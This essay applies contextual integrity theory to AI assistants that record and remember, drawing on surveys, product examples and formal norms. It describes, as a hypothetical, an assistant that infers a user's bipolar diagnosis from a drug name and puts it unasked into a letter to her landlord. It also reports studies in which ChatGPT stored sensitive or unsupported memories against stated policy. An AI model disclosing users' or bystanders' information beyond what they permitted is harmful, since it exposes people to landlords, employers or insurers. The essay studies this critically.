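# Contextual integrity as a standard for AI assistants that record and remember

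## What contextual integrity says and what a recording assistant does

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, proposed in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book. On her account, people keep their privacy as long as information about them moves in the ways the social setting leads them to expect.

A recording assistant is an AI system that continuously captures its user's speech, surroundings or screen and later uses the record to answer questions or help with tasks. Many chatbots have a more limited form of this ability, called persistent memory, which stores facts about a user from one conversation for use in later ones. Both kinds of system move personal information out of the setting where it arose, and some of that information is about people who never chose to use the system. Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity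 to judge such movements of information.

### Neither secrecy nor control

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) started from surveillance in public places, with examples such as closed-circuit television, shopper cards and biometrics. These practices made people uneasy but were hard to object to under the leading theories of privacy, since anyone may look at a person in a street or a shop. She took the idea that social life consists of separate spheres, each with its own rules for distributing goods, from the political philosopher Michael Walzer and applied it to information.

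A toll road example in Nissenbaum's short 2007 essay *Privacy in Context* shows what the older theories missed. A collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and kept at most a passing memory of a car. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a database that also holds past trips and credit card details. The database keeps this information permanently, and many people besides the collector can get at it. The driver is as much in public as before, but different people now get the information, in far more detail and on different terms.

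Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that people keep their privacy when their information goes where it should. In her view, tenants who tell a building's owner about their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings to the state give up no privacy. She blames the familiar talk of trading privacy for security or convenience on the definition of privacy as secrecy, under which every useful exchange of information reduces privacy.

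The rival definition, privacy as control over information about oneself, has had more influence on websites, where it appears as a notice and a consent button. Nissenbaum's main objection is that control is only one of many conditions under which information may properly pass. A witness under oath has no choice about answering. A physician must report certain diseases to public health officials whatever the patient prefers, and Nissenbaum defends that rule in *Privacy in Context* (2010), arguing that it serves the values of health care itself.

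Consent can also mean little when people do give it. A notice that lists every recipient and use of the data is too long for anyone to read, and a short one leaves out the details that matter. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, calls this the transparency paradox. Patients rarely understand the consent form for an operation either, but they can rely on medical training, licensing boards and professional codes. Someone who turns on a recording assistant has much less to rely on, and the people they talk to may never see a form.

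She replaces both definitions with a right to live in a world where expectations about personal information are "for the most part, met".

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Those expectations come from contexts. A context here is an area of social life, such as health care, education, the family or the workplace, with its own roles, activities, rules and purposes. Nissenbaum came to see the purposes as central to the definition, and wrote in 2019 that she had not stressed them enough before. In the 2007 essay, an imaginary visitor from outer space reports home every role and routine in a hospital but doesn't mention that the hospital exists to relieve illness. Without that purpose, the audience can't make sense of the report.

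The word "context" is easy to misread. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a consumer right to "respect for context", and industry commenters took "context" to mean the technical platform, the industry or the company's business model. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that these readings would change little. If a business model were the context, a company could set people's privacy expectations by deciding how to make money.

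The same argument applies to AI assistants, which, like the telephone, are not contexts in themselves. Someone who wears a recorder all day takes it through a kitchen, an office and perhaps a clinic, and each has its own rules about who may learn what. One privacy setting is unlikely to fit them all.

Such rules are called informational norms. Some are laws, such as the American regulations on medical records. Many are customs, such as not repeating the details of a friend's troubled marriage and not asking coworkers about their salaries. The first version of the theory had two kinds of norms, which Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of appropriateness determine what type of information is fit to reveal. For example, it is appropriate to tell a doctor about one's physical condition but not one's salary. Norms of distribution determine where the information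 may go next. Later attempts to formalize the theory showed that the type of information plays the same role in a norm as the other elements, so Nissenbaum merged the two kinds into one form with five parameters.

The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient receives it. Each is identified by role, such as physician, employer or friend, rather than by name. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a school grade. The transmission principle is the condition under which the fact passes, such as confidentiality, consent, legal compulsion or payment. When a bank checks a mortgage applicant's credit, the applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the credit report are the information type, and the applicant's signed waiver is the transmission principle.

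An analyst has to specify all five parameters. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people rated short descriptions of situations. Their answers supported her view that a description missing a parameter is ambiguous, and that different people fill the gap differently.

Suppose that a patient has epilepsy. In each flow below the subject is the patient and the information type is the diagnosis.

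| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Fits the norms of health care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tells a new doctor | Patient | Doctor | In confidence | Yes |
| Doctor consults a specialist | Doctor | Specialist | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Doctor tells the patient's employer | Doctor | Employer | Without the patient's knowledge | No |
| Doctor writes to the employer at the patient's request | Doctor | Employer | With the patient's consent | Yes |

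The fact is the same in every row, and sharing it with the employer is not always wrong. The norm against telling employers without the patient's knowledge also protects health. If patients feared that their medical information would reach the wrong people, some would lie to their doctors or avoid them, harming their own health and sometimes other people's.

Some people hold such norms more strongly than others. In a 2010 CauseGlobal interview, *Radical Shock*, Nissenbaum recalled asking an audience of Princeton alumni how they would feel if a job interviewer demanded their medical records. The older people were much more indignant than the younger ones, many of whom said they would not mind. One audience is weak evidence, but the story is a reason to ask people which information flows they accept before trusting an analyst's sense of what is normal.

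*Contextual Integrity*, an online glossary of the theory by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, lists conformance, breach and lacuna as the three possible results of comparing a flow with the norms. A flow that conforms needs no further analysis. A breach departs from an existing norm and is at first sight a violation, though it may still be justifiable. In a lacuna, no norm covers the flow. Breaches and lacunae both require evaluating the effects on the people involved, the relevant moral and political principles, and the purposes of the context.

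The 2010 book distinguished less clearly between breaking a norm and having no norm that applies. Under its test, any change in actors, information types or transmission principles counted as a violation at first sight. Nissenbaum conceded that this made the theory "inherently conservative" until the change was further evaluated on its merits. By 2015 she was writing about information flows that disturb people because they were previously impossible, not because they break an explicit rule. In 2019 she accepted that many new practices have no older counterpart to compare them with.

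Some of what recording assistants do is hard to classify under contextual integrity. Suppose a patient's device records what the doctor says. Patients have always been free to repeat their doctor's words or take notes, but that custom developed around human memory and notepads, and it does not settle whether a company may hold a recording of the doctor's voice. One analyst could say that no existing norm covers the case, and another that the recording breaches the doctor's expectation that only the clinic keeps a record.

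Whether five parameters are enough is also disputed. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalizing the theory, has urged her to add a sixth, the use that the recipient makes of the information, and in 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". An assistant's memory makes the proposal more pressing. A company might store a remark to help the user plan a dinner, then use it to choose an advertisement, without passing it to anyone else. With only five parameters, the analyst has to write the purpose into the transmission principle, as a condition that the information be used only for that purpose.

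### From capture to answer

Recording assistants differ in their hardware, but most follow the same sequence. For example, a body-worn recorder might pick up a colleague saying at lunch that she has given up coffee and wine, and that she cannot meet on Thursday mornings because she has clinic appointments.

A recording assistant first captures sound, images or the contents of a screen, either continuously or when something triggers it. The Looki L1, a wearable camera studied in *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026), records a short clip when it detects a meaningful change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. A chatbot with memory needs no sensor, because the user types or speaks to it directly.

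Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript, sometimes with a label for each speaker, and an image model writes a description of what the camera or screen showed.

Next, a language model extracts from the text what seems worth keeping. An hour of lunch may be reduced to a few lines, one of them "colleague at clinic on Thursday mornings". Who decides what to keep has changed over time in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, presents memory as how ChatGPT learns a user's preferences, projects and constraints. The saved memories of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, by OpenAI's account, it added a process called dreaming, which composes memories in the background from the user's chat history. In the theory's terms, this changed a transmission principle,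 because the user's explicit request was no longer necessary.

The system stores the extracted lines on the user's device or on a company's servers, with or without the original recording. A company that keeps its promise to erase the audio after an hour may still hold the line about the clinic years later.

When the user asks a question, the software searches for relevant stored passages and adds them to the language model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a Looki wearer ask about the recent past in ordinary language. The model then writes an answer or carries out a task. The colleague's Thursdays may come up when the user is looking for a meeting time, which is helpful, but they may also turn up in a draft email that explains her absence to the whole department.

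### The products and their ancestors

ChatGPT is the obvious example of chatbot memory. Its new memory system updates memories as time passes, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. OpenAI released it first to paying subscribers in the United States in June 2026, with free users due to follow within weeks. OpenAI designed it for hundreds of millions of users and memories that span several years.

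The best-known screen recorder is Microsoft's Recall, a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the screenshots searchable. Microsoft withdrew it in 2024, rebuilt its security and relaunched it, but fewer than one in ten Windows 11 computers can run it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. In November 2026, the German news item *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned a wider release after some changes. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes a different design that Microsoft is meanwhile testing, an app that stores only what the user chooses to save, so the user rather than a timer starts each flow of information. The distinction between chatbots and screen recorders is also becoming less clear. ChatGPT on the Mac now has an optional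 record of computer activity, which Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* likens to Recall.

Microphones worn on the body capture the speech of the user and everyone else within range. Apple's Siri Recap, for example, records conversations through a watch. Body-worn cameras, such as the Looki L1, on sale since August 2025, also capture images.

Devices for lifelogging, the continuous automatic recording of one's own daily life, existed long before assistants built on language models. SenseCam, a Microsoft Research camera of the early 2000s, hung from the neck and took photographs when its sensors detected a change. The Narrative Clip, a small Swedish camera from the following decade, took one every thirty seconds. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a display, recorded on command, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Ma and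 colleagues describe earlier wearables as largely tools for manual recording. That is true of Glass, but SenseCam and the Narrative Clip took photographs without the wearer's intervention, so automatic capture is not new.

Language models have changed what happens to the record afterwards. A camera that takes one picture every thirty seconds produces 1,920 photographs in sixteen waking hours, and somebody used to have to look through them. A language model can turn such an archive into daily summaries and answer questions about it. Ma and colleagues analyzed 5,053 social media comments on the Looki L1, in English and Chinese, and found that people worried about how AI might summarize events and infer intentions, as well as about the recording itself. Some English-language commenters looked forward to using the device as a witness in private quarrels. The comments concern a single product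 in its first months on sale, so they are better evidence of what the worries are than of how many people share them.

Inference is the harder problem for the theory. Nissenbaum's 2019 article retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to murder. Later a guest says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder, though neither remark reveals this alone. Nissenbaum places such conclusions higher on a "data food chain" than the facts they are drawn from, and she asks whether the norms for those facts are sufficient for the conclusions.

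The colleague at lunch told her companion about coffee, wine and a clinic. She did not say she was pregnant, but a model with the transcript could well infer it. The archive would then hold either a fact she may have told nobody or a false statement about her that she cannot see or correct.

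## Listing the information flows a memory feature creates

A memory feature moves many kinds of information to many recipients, so an analyst has to identify each flow and judge it separately rather than call the whole feature appropriate or inappropriate.

Nissenbaum's 2010 book sets out nine steps for judging a new practice, and the first four produce a list of its information flows. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, turn the steps into questions. What are people doing, and with what tools? What types of information move, and why? Who sends the information, who receives it, and who is it about? What has to happen before it may move? The answers fit a template from *Context Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training language models to apply privacy rules: a sender transmits a subject's information to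 a recipient under a transmission principle.

### A drug name on its way to a landlord

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot with memory whether she can take ibuprofen while she is on lithium. Lithium mainly treats bipolar disorder, though doctors also prescribe it for depression that other drugs have not relieved. Five months later she asks the same chatbot to write to her landlord about a boiler that bangs at night. In its draft, the chatbot writes that the repair is urgent because she has bipolar disorder and lost sleep could make her ill.

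She is the subject of every flow along the way. The other four parameters change as follows.

| Stage | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker to device | User | Assistant | Name of a drug | To answer this question | Starting point |
| Device to company | App on her phone | Company that runs the assistant | The full question, tied to her account | Under the company's privacy policy | Sender, recipient, type, principle |
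| Raw record to inferred fact | Company | The same company's memory store | A diagnosis | For use in any later conversation, without her request | Type, principle |
| Stored fact to later answer | Memory store | User, now writing as a tenant | The diagnosis | Because it seems relevant to the letter | Sender, recipient, principle |
| Assistant to third party | Assistant, in her name | Landlord | The diagnosis | Without her request to mention it | Sender, recipient, principle |

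It is debatable whether the inference belongs in the list. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and here the company is both sender and recipient. A strict reading would exclude the inference, but leaving it out would make it hard to explain how a drug name led to a diagnosis. It is safer to keep the row and mark it as a change made inside one organization.

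Showing the user her diagnosis in a draft is harmless if she alone reads it, and it gives her a chance to delete the sentence. If she leaves it in and sends the letter herself, she has arguably chosen to tell the landlord, but she never makes that choice if the assistant sends the letter on its own. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on assistants that call outside software tools, argues that permission to see information is not permission to pass it on. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a product-support request. The paper counts it as a violation when an assistant uses information for an incompatible purpose, sends it to an inappropriate recipient, or sends more than the task requires. The letter fails at least the last test, since a landlord can fix a boiler without knowing the tenant's diagnosis. If the assistant uses an outside mailing service,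 that service is another recipient and needs its own row.

With a recording assistant, the list would start differently. The woman might mention the lithium to her sister in the kitchen while a recorder is running. The sister receives the fact in confidence, as family, and the device receives it although nobody was talking to the device. *Use Case*, a short 2018 paper by Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues on voice assistants that listen without a trigger word, asked whether one conversation can be in more than one context at once, and whether the people in it may disagree about the context. The analyst doesn't have to settle this to list the flows. The flow to the sister and the flow to the device get separate rows, and a system that filters speech at capture may remove the flow to the device.

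### The company as a separate recipient

Users may care about the difference between the first two rows of the table, which are easy to merge because only the assistant appears on the screen. A survey can ask users about each recipient separately. Someone who is content for software to use a drug name to answer her question has not agreed that a company may hold the question under her account. A flow list with one row for both would record her as agreeing to both.

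The two recipients, the assistant and the company behind it, also have different roles. Nissenbaum explains that it matters whether a recipient is a doctor or just "Person A", because a doctor's training and obligations let us make sense of the norms. An assistant that answers a question about drug interactions does a pharmacist's work without having a pharmacist's duties, while the company is a commercial supplier.

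The information may also travel beyond the company. Malkin and colleagues noted that police had already asked for recordings from home voice assistants, that patent filings by Amazon and Google described using such data for advertising, and that outside developers could run their own applications on the devices. They asked whether a conversation might be appropriate for one application and inappropriate for another. Nissenbaum adds that a firm not allowed to obtain certain data from another can often get it by buying that firm, and that nearly all privacy policies contain a clause allowing this. A complete list therefore includes the company, its likely successors and outside applications.

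An outsider can usually learn about these flows only from the privacy policy and from how the product behaves. The company can learn more, but this takes work because large firms often don't know where all their own data goes. A talk by Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, described a tool called Grok (unrelated to the chatbot) that he and his colleagues built for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Grok labels stored data by type and programs by purpose, then follows the labels as data passes between programs. About 200 manual annotations were enough to label 60 percent of the network. Datta called the inventory "likely incomplete", but it let Microsoft automatically check its advertising software against written rules, such as a ban on using full internet addresses for advertising.

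### From "for this conversation" to "from now on"

Suppose the company infers nothing and stores only the sentence "user takes lithium". The subject, the company and the type of information are the same as on the day she asked, but she gave the information for one answer and the company now keeps it for all later ones. Only the transmission principle has changed, so the change is easy to miss. Nissenbaum gives a similar example about video cameras in public places. People can see which passersby are looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. The camera therefore removes reciprocity, which was one of the conditions on the flow, even if any passerby could have seen the same people, as its defenders say.

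*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how disabled people reason about what they tell AI systems, describes memory as producing a "temporal version" of the problem of information crossing contexts. It cites studies in which users of ChatGPT's memory valued being remembered but didn't fully understand what the system stored. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that when a user shares medical information to get health advice, reusing it later can be a violation even if the user shared it voluntarily and opted in to memory. That seems right for the lithium question, because turning on a memory setting is consent to storage in general and gives little indication that the user agreed to the information reaching a landlord.

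Conditions like these refer to time, so a precise statement of them needs a language that can refer to time. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, supplied one, with Nissenbaum among the authors. They used temporal logic, a branch of logic with symbols for "at some time in the past" and "at every time in the future", to write informational norms as formulas about people who send each other messages. One of their norms comes from HIPAA, the American law on health information. It covers psychotherapy notes that a "covered entity", such as a hospital, sends to the patient. In slightly simplified form it looks like this, where ∧ means "and", → means "only if", ∃ means "there is", and ◆ means "at some time in the past":

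inrole(p₁, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(p₂, individual) ∧ (q = p₂) ∧ (t ∈ psychotherapy-notes) → ◆ ∃p (inrole(p, psychiatrist) ∧ send(p, p₁, approval))

In words, a hospital may send psychotherapy notes about a patient to that patient only if a psychiatrist has previously sent the hospital an approval. The five parameters are the sender p₁, the recipient p₂, the subject q (here the same person as the recipient), the information type t, and the transmission principle, which is everything after the arrow.

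The psychotherapy norm is negative, meaning it forbids a flow unless a condition holds. Positive norms permit a flow if a condition holds, as when HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. According to *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), a transmission is lawful if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm. So a general permission to show patients their own records doesn't release psychotherapy notes that the psychiatrist hasn't approved.

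A norm for the letter can take the same form:

inrole(p₁, assistant) ∧ inrole(p₂, landlord) ∧ inrole(q, tenant) ∧ (t ∈ health) → ◆ send(q, p₁, approval)

An assistant may send a landlord health information about a tenant only if the tenant has previously told the assistant that it may. This norm is too weak because ◆ covers the whole past, so a remark from two years ago would count as approval, and so might a box the tenant ticked when she set up her account. DeYoung and colleagues' logic can also refer to clock time, so the norm could require approval within the last hour, or since she asked for this letter. It can also state duties about the future. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the American law on financial privacy, a bank must send its customers a privacy notice at least once a year for as long as they remain customers. Under HIPAA, a hospital that could not ask a patient in a coma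 must ask once that becomes practicable. A memory feature could carry a similar duty to tell the user what it has stored.

Formal notation does not determine which norms are right. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) calls the norm an "input" to the framework of Barth and colleagues, who took their norms from legislation. Later researchers have surveyed the public for norms. Automatic checking has limits too. DeYoung and colleagues translated into logic all the parts of the two laws that govern transmission, and estimated that an organization could enforce 12 of 15 clauses of the financial law, but only 47 of 84 clauses of HIPAA, with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. Some clauses depend on things that software cannot easily observe, such as the purpose of a disclosure or whether a hospital suspects that a death resulted from a crime. Checking the formulas also requires someone to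 have labeled each message with the right information type. Datta listed "What is the 'type' (or topic) of a piece of data?" among the questions still open in 2018. Language models make the question harder, because they can produce information of a type that was in none of the messages.

### Facts made out of other facts

The woman told the assistant about a drug, but the landlord read about a psychiatric diagnosis. The diagnosis is higher on what Nissenbaum calls the data food chain because it can be inferred from the drug name. Nissenbaum's best-known example of such an inference is the American retailer Target, which analyzed purchases to find out which customers were pregnant. People who accepted that the store recorded their purchases were shocked that it could infer a pregnancy from them.

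She describes a common defense of the practice: a company that lawfully holds raw data may draw any conclusions it likes from them, and the rules for the raw data still apply to those conclusions. On this view, a health insurer that acquires fitness app data could treat its predictions about a customer's heart under the loose rules for step counts. She observes that common sense suggests the reverse, and that vitamin purchases should get some of the protection people expect for a pregnancy.

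Nissenbaum accepts neither direction as a general rule. In her view, the statistical quality of an inference has no bearing on whether the resulting flow is appropriate. The analyst has to judge the inferred fact by the norms for facts of its own type, and heart disease ordinarily comes under medical confidentiality however an insurer learned of it. She compares this with explosives, which are not acceptable just because fertilizer and fuel are harmless to sell separately. Sometimes it is reasonable to tighten the rules for the underlying information as well. The United States did this with Social Security numbers once it became clear how useful they were for fraud, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 many people demanded the same for records of who had phoned whom.

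The third row of the flow list therefore has to include "diagnosis", however freely the woman mentioned the drug. The row also needs a note on how reliable the inference is, because people take lithium for more than one condition. If she has depression, the company has stored a false diagnosis and the landlord has received it as true.

The theory is harder to apply at the bottom of the chain, to what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, motion readings and bare GPS coordinates. Norms apply to information that means something to people, and hardly anyone has expectations about an electrical pulse. She describes a manufacturer of lighting and temperature controls who could not see what privacy had to do with motion sensors, even though their readings can reveal where people are in a building. Her research with Kirsten Martin found that people are more discerning about location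 data when a description names a meaningful place than when it mentions coordinates. A list of flows for a wearable recorder should therefore say "wearer is at a hospital" wherever the system could work this out.

One objection to listing flows is that no analyst can foresee every conclusion a model might draw. Nissenbaum concedes that examining flows case by case cannot keep up, so she puts the burden of proof on the companies, which draw these conclusions as a business and have a fairly good idea of what they can derive from which data.

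### What ChatGPT had stored

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The participants used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their data, which they gave to the researchers. The researchers searched the files for the records ChatGPT leaves when it updates its memory and found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants.

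Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, about 4 percent, and the system created the rest without a request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. The transmission principle at the storage stage would therefore be "because the system judged it useful" in most rows of a flow list for ChatGPT.

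The researchers had the language model GPT-4o label the entries using the definitions in European law. It labeled 28 percent as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health and religion. Health information appeared in the memories of 35 percent of participants. OpenAI's stated policy is not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Seven percent of the 2,050 entries is about 144, so even if all 84 user requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 entries would have violated the policy. The exact number is uncertain because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74 percent of the time on average.

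Other entries combine different kinds of information in a single line. One recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money. An assistant might reasonably use the medical part in a health conversation, but a tenant would want to keep the part about money out of a letter to a landlord. A system that retrieves whole entries would bring up both parts.

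Dash and colleagues also measured how faithful the memories were to what users had said. They report that 84 percent of memories are directly grounded in the user's own context, but this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. It falls to 47 percent when entries are compared only with the messages that triggered them. In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversations. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. Others were for real guesses, such as the memory "User likes Nirvana" for a user who had asked for "bands like Nirvana."

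By this measure, about one entry in seven was a reasonable inference that the user had not stated, as happened with the lithium question. The proportions may have changed, since the study predates the memory system OpenAI released in June 2026. The researchers also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and found that storing something from every query would expose still more sensitive information. An assistant that summarizes a whole day of speech comes closer to this kind of storage than a chatbot does.

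### Three hundred and sixty flows, and which to examine

The letter needed five rows because it followed one fact along one path. A list for the whole feature covers every combination of speaker, information type, recipient and condition. A recorder might pick up five kinds of speaker (the wearer, a partner, a friend, a colleague and a doctor) mentioning four types of information (health, money, work and relationships). That information could go to six recipients (the company, an outside application, an advertiser, an employer, a landlord and an insurer) under three conditions (the speaker agreed, only the wearer agreed, or nobody was asked). That makes 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 flows.

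Even this count assumes that people talk only about themselves. If each of the five can also talk about the other four, there are 1,800 flows. Some remarks also concern several people at once. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests how language models handle information that belongs to more than one person, treats these cases separately because earlier tests mixed them with simpler ones.

Nissenbaum allows an analyst to hold a parameter fixed when the setting justifies it. In a clinic, the subject is usually the patient, and a hospital's access system handles a limited set of staff roles and record types. A general-purpose assistant has no such limits, because its user may discuss a prescription and a lease in the same hour. But within a single scenario, such as writing to a landlord about a boiler, the analyst can fix the assistant as sender and the landlord as recipient, and vary only the information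 and the conditions.

It makes sense to begin with scenarios in which the recipient has power over the subject, such as a landlord, employer or insurer, because the subject could lose a home or a job. Flows about someone other than the user come next, since that person has no settings to change and may never learn of the record. Inferred facts deserve more attention than stated ones, and information types that are common in real memory stores deserve more than rare ones. Health information ranks near the top by that measure, based on the evidence of Dash and colleagues. An analyst who wants to know which parameter matters should also choose pairs of flows that differ in only one parameter.

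The selection should include flows that ought to happen. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) stresses that society depends on rules that require information to be shared as well as rules that forbid it, and a list of only suspected leaks would favor an assistant that never told anyone anything. CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with memory, pairs invented user profiles with tasks for which only some of the facts are appropriate to share. For the woman with the lithium prescription, a short list might include three flows. In the first, the assistant mentions her diagnosis to the landlord unasked. In the second, it mentions the diagnosis at her request, because she is asking for a change to the flat on grounds of disability. In the third, it orders a painkiller from an online pharmacy and tells the pharmacist about the lithium, which the pharmacist needs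 to know to check that the two are safe together.

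## Asking users which flows they accept

An analyst with a short list of flows still has to find out which ones people accept. Researchers usually use vignette surveys, in which people rate short descriptions of situations whose details vary systematically. Interviews take longer and reach fewer people, but they reveal the reasons for people's answers and any mistaken beliefs behind them.

### How a vignette survey works

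The researcher writes one flow as a short story with gaps. For the letter to the landlord, the story might read: "You are sleeping badly and ask an AI assistant to write to [your landlord / your new doctor]. The letter mentions a diagnosis that you told the assistant about months ago. The assistant [asked you first / did not ask you]." Two gaps with two fillings each make four stories, all with the same subject, sender and information type. When two stories differ in only one gap, a systematic difference between their ratings must come from that gap.

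Each respondent reads all four stories in random order and rates each one from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). The average ratings below are invented for illustration.

| Recipient | Assistant asked first | Assistant did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| New doctor | 80 | 60 |
| Landlord | 50 | 10 |

Asking first raises the average rating across the two recipients from 35 to 65. The average rating across asking and not asking is 70 for the doctor and 30 for the landlord.

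People also differ in how generously they rate. Suppose Ana gives the doctor's letter 70 if the assistant asked and 50 if it didn't, while Ben, who dislikes AI, gives 30 and 10. Asking is worth 20 points to each of them. But if Ana had seen only the letter written without asking and Ben only the other one, the comparison would be 50 against 30, and asking would seem to make things worse. Researchers avoid this by showing everyone several stories and fitting a mixed model, which is a regression with an extra term for each person:

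rating = b₀ + b₁ × doctor + b₂ × asked + u + e

"Doctor" is 1 if the letter goes to the doctor and 0 if it goes to the landlord, and "asked" works the same way. The term u is how far this person's ratings usually are above or below everyone else's, and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. For the table above, b₀ is 15, b₁ is 40 and b₂ is 30.

This model predicts a rating of 15 for the landlord's letter written without asking, but the table has 10. The error arises because asking raises the rating by 40 points with the landlord and only 20 with the doctor. A researcher can capture this difference by adding an interaction, a term for the combination of recipient and asking. Contextual integrity gives a reason to expect interactions, since a condition that matters a great deal with one recipient may hardly matter with another.

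Analysts often want a simpler figure, the share of people who find a flow acceptable. Suppose 150 of 300 respondents do. The standard error of that proportion is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or about 0.029, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 5.7 points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 56 percent, so the survey can't show whether most people accept the flow. If each respondent had seen only one of the four stories, about 75 people would have rated each, and the margin would be 11.3 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,070 people.

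The margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and most of these surveys use volunteers from paid online panels. An average rating of 50 is also ambiguous, because it can mean that all the respondents were indifferent or that half were content and half were appalled.

### Three hundred ChatGPT users

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied the method to 300 American users of ChatGPT. Each vignette described the user's conversations going to an outside organization, and seven details varied at random: the kind of recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it got, whether the user had consented or knew, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether anyone had removed identifying details. These details combine into 10,080 possible vignettes. Each participant rated 30 of them for both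 how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings of each kind.

Only the safeguards moved the ratings reliably. The table gives the estimated change in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User never told, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked, instead of asked in advance | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
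| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

None of the seven recipients, which included a government agency, an insurer and a charitable foundation, differed reliably from the hospital. Sending the data to China instead of keeping it in the United States raised concern by 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error, and sending it to the European Union made no difference. The type of conversation and the purpose did not affect concern either.

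Tran and colleagues stress the value of asking people in advance, but by their own estimates, participants rated a flow they had only heard about almost as highly as one they had agreed to. Participants seem to have objected more to secrecy than to the lack of a choice.

The effects are also small. Dropping consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details together lowers the appropriateness rating by about 7.5 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 31. Even with every safeguard in place and an American hospital as recipient, the model's estimate for appropriateness is only 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50.

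Another part of the questionnaire is closer to what a memory feature does. Tran and colleagues asked how willing people were to give a chatbot access to various records in exchange for more personal answers. Willingness averaged 63 for the chatbot's own conversation history, 35 for search history, 21 for the user's device and 17 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month barely changed these averages. People were lukewarm about letting their chat history improve search results (48) and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (27). They were fairly content for a chatbot to remember what they had told it but reluctant to let information move into or out of the chat, as contextual integrity predicts. However, the researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, so the answers are more exploratory than the vignette results.

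### Smart speakers, where the recipient counted most

An earlier and larger survey gave the recipient much more weight. *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) analyzed answers from 1,738 people, about half of whom used a voice assistant such as Alexa. The assistant was always the sender and its user always the subject. The researchers varied the recipient, the conditions and 15 types of data, from weather requests to bank details. Recipients included people, such as a partner, a neighbor or a housekeeper, and organizations, namely the assistant's provider, the outside developers of its apps (called skills), advertising agencies and the police. Each participant rated 24 of 120 scenarios on a five-point scale.

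Abdi and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, sorted the rest into acceptable and unacceptable, and added variables to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that improved it most. In both of their models, the recipient was added first, followed by the type of data when the recipient was a person and by the conditions when it was an organization.

Other things being equal, the odds that respondents accepted a flow to a partner were about 26 times the odds for a flow to visitors in general. The odds for a skill that needed the data to do its job were about eight times those for an advertising agency and five times those for a skill that had no use for the data. The odds for the assistant's provider were about the same as for the police.

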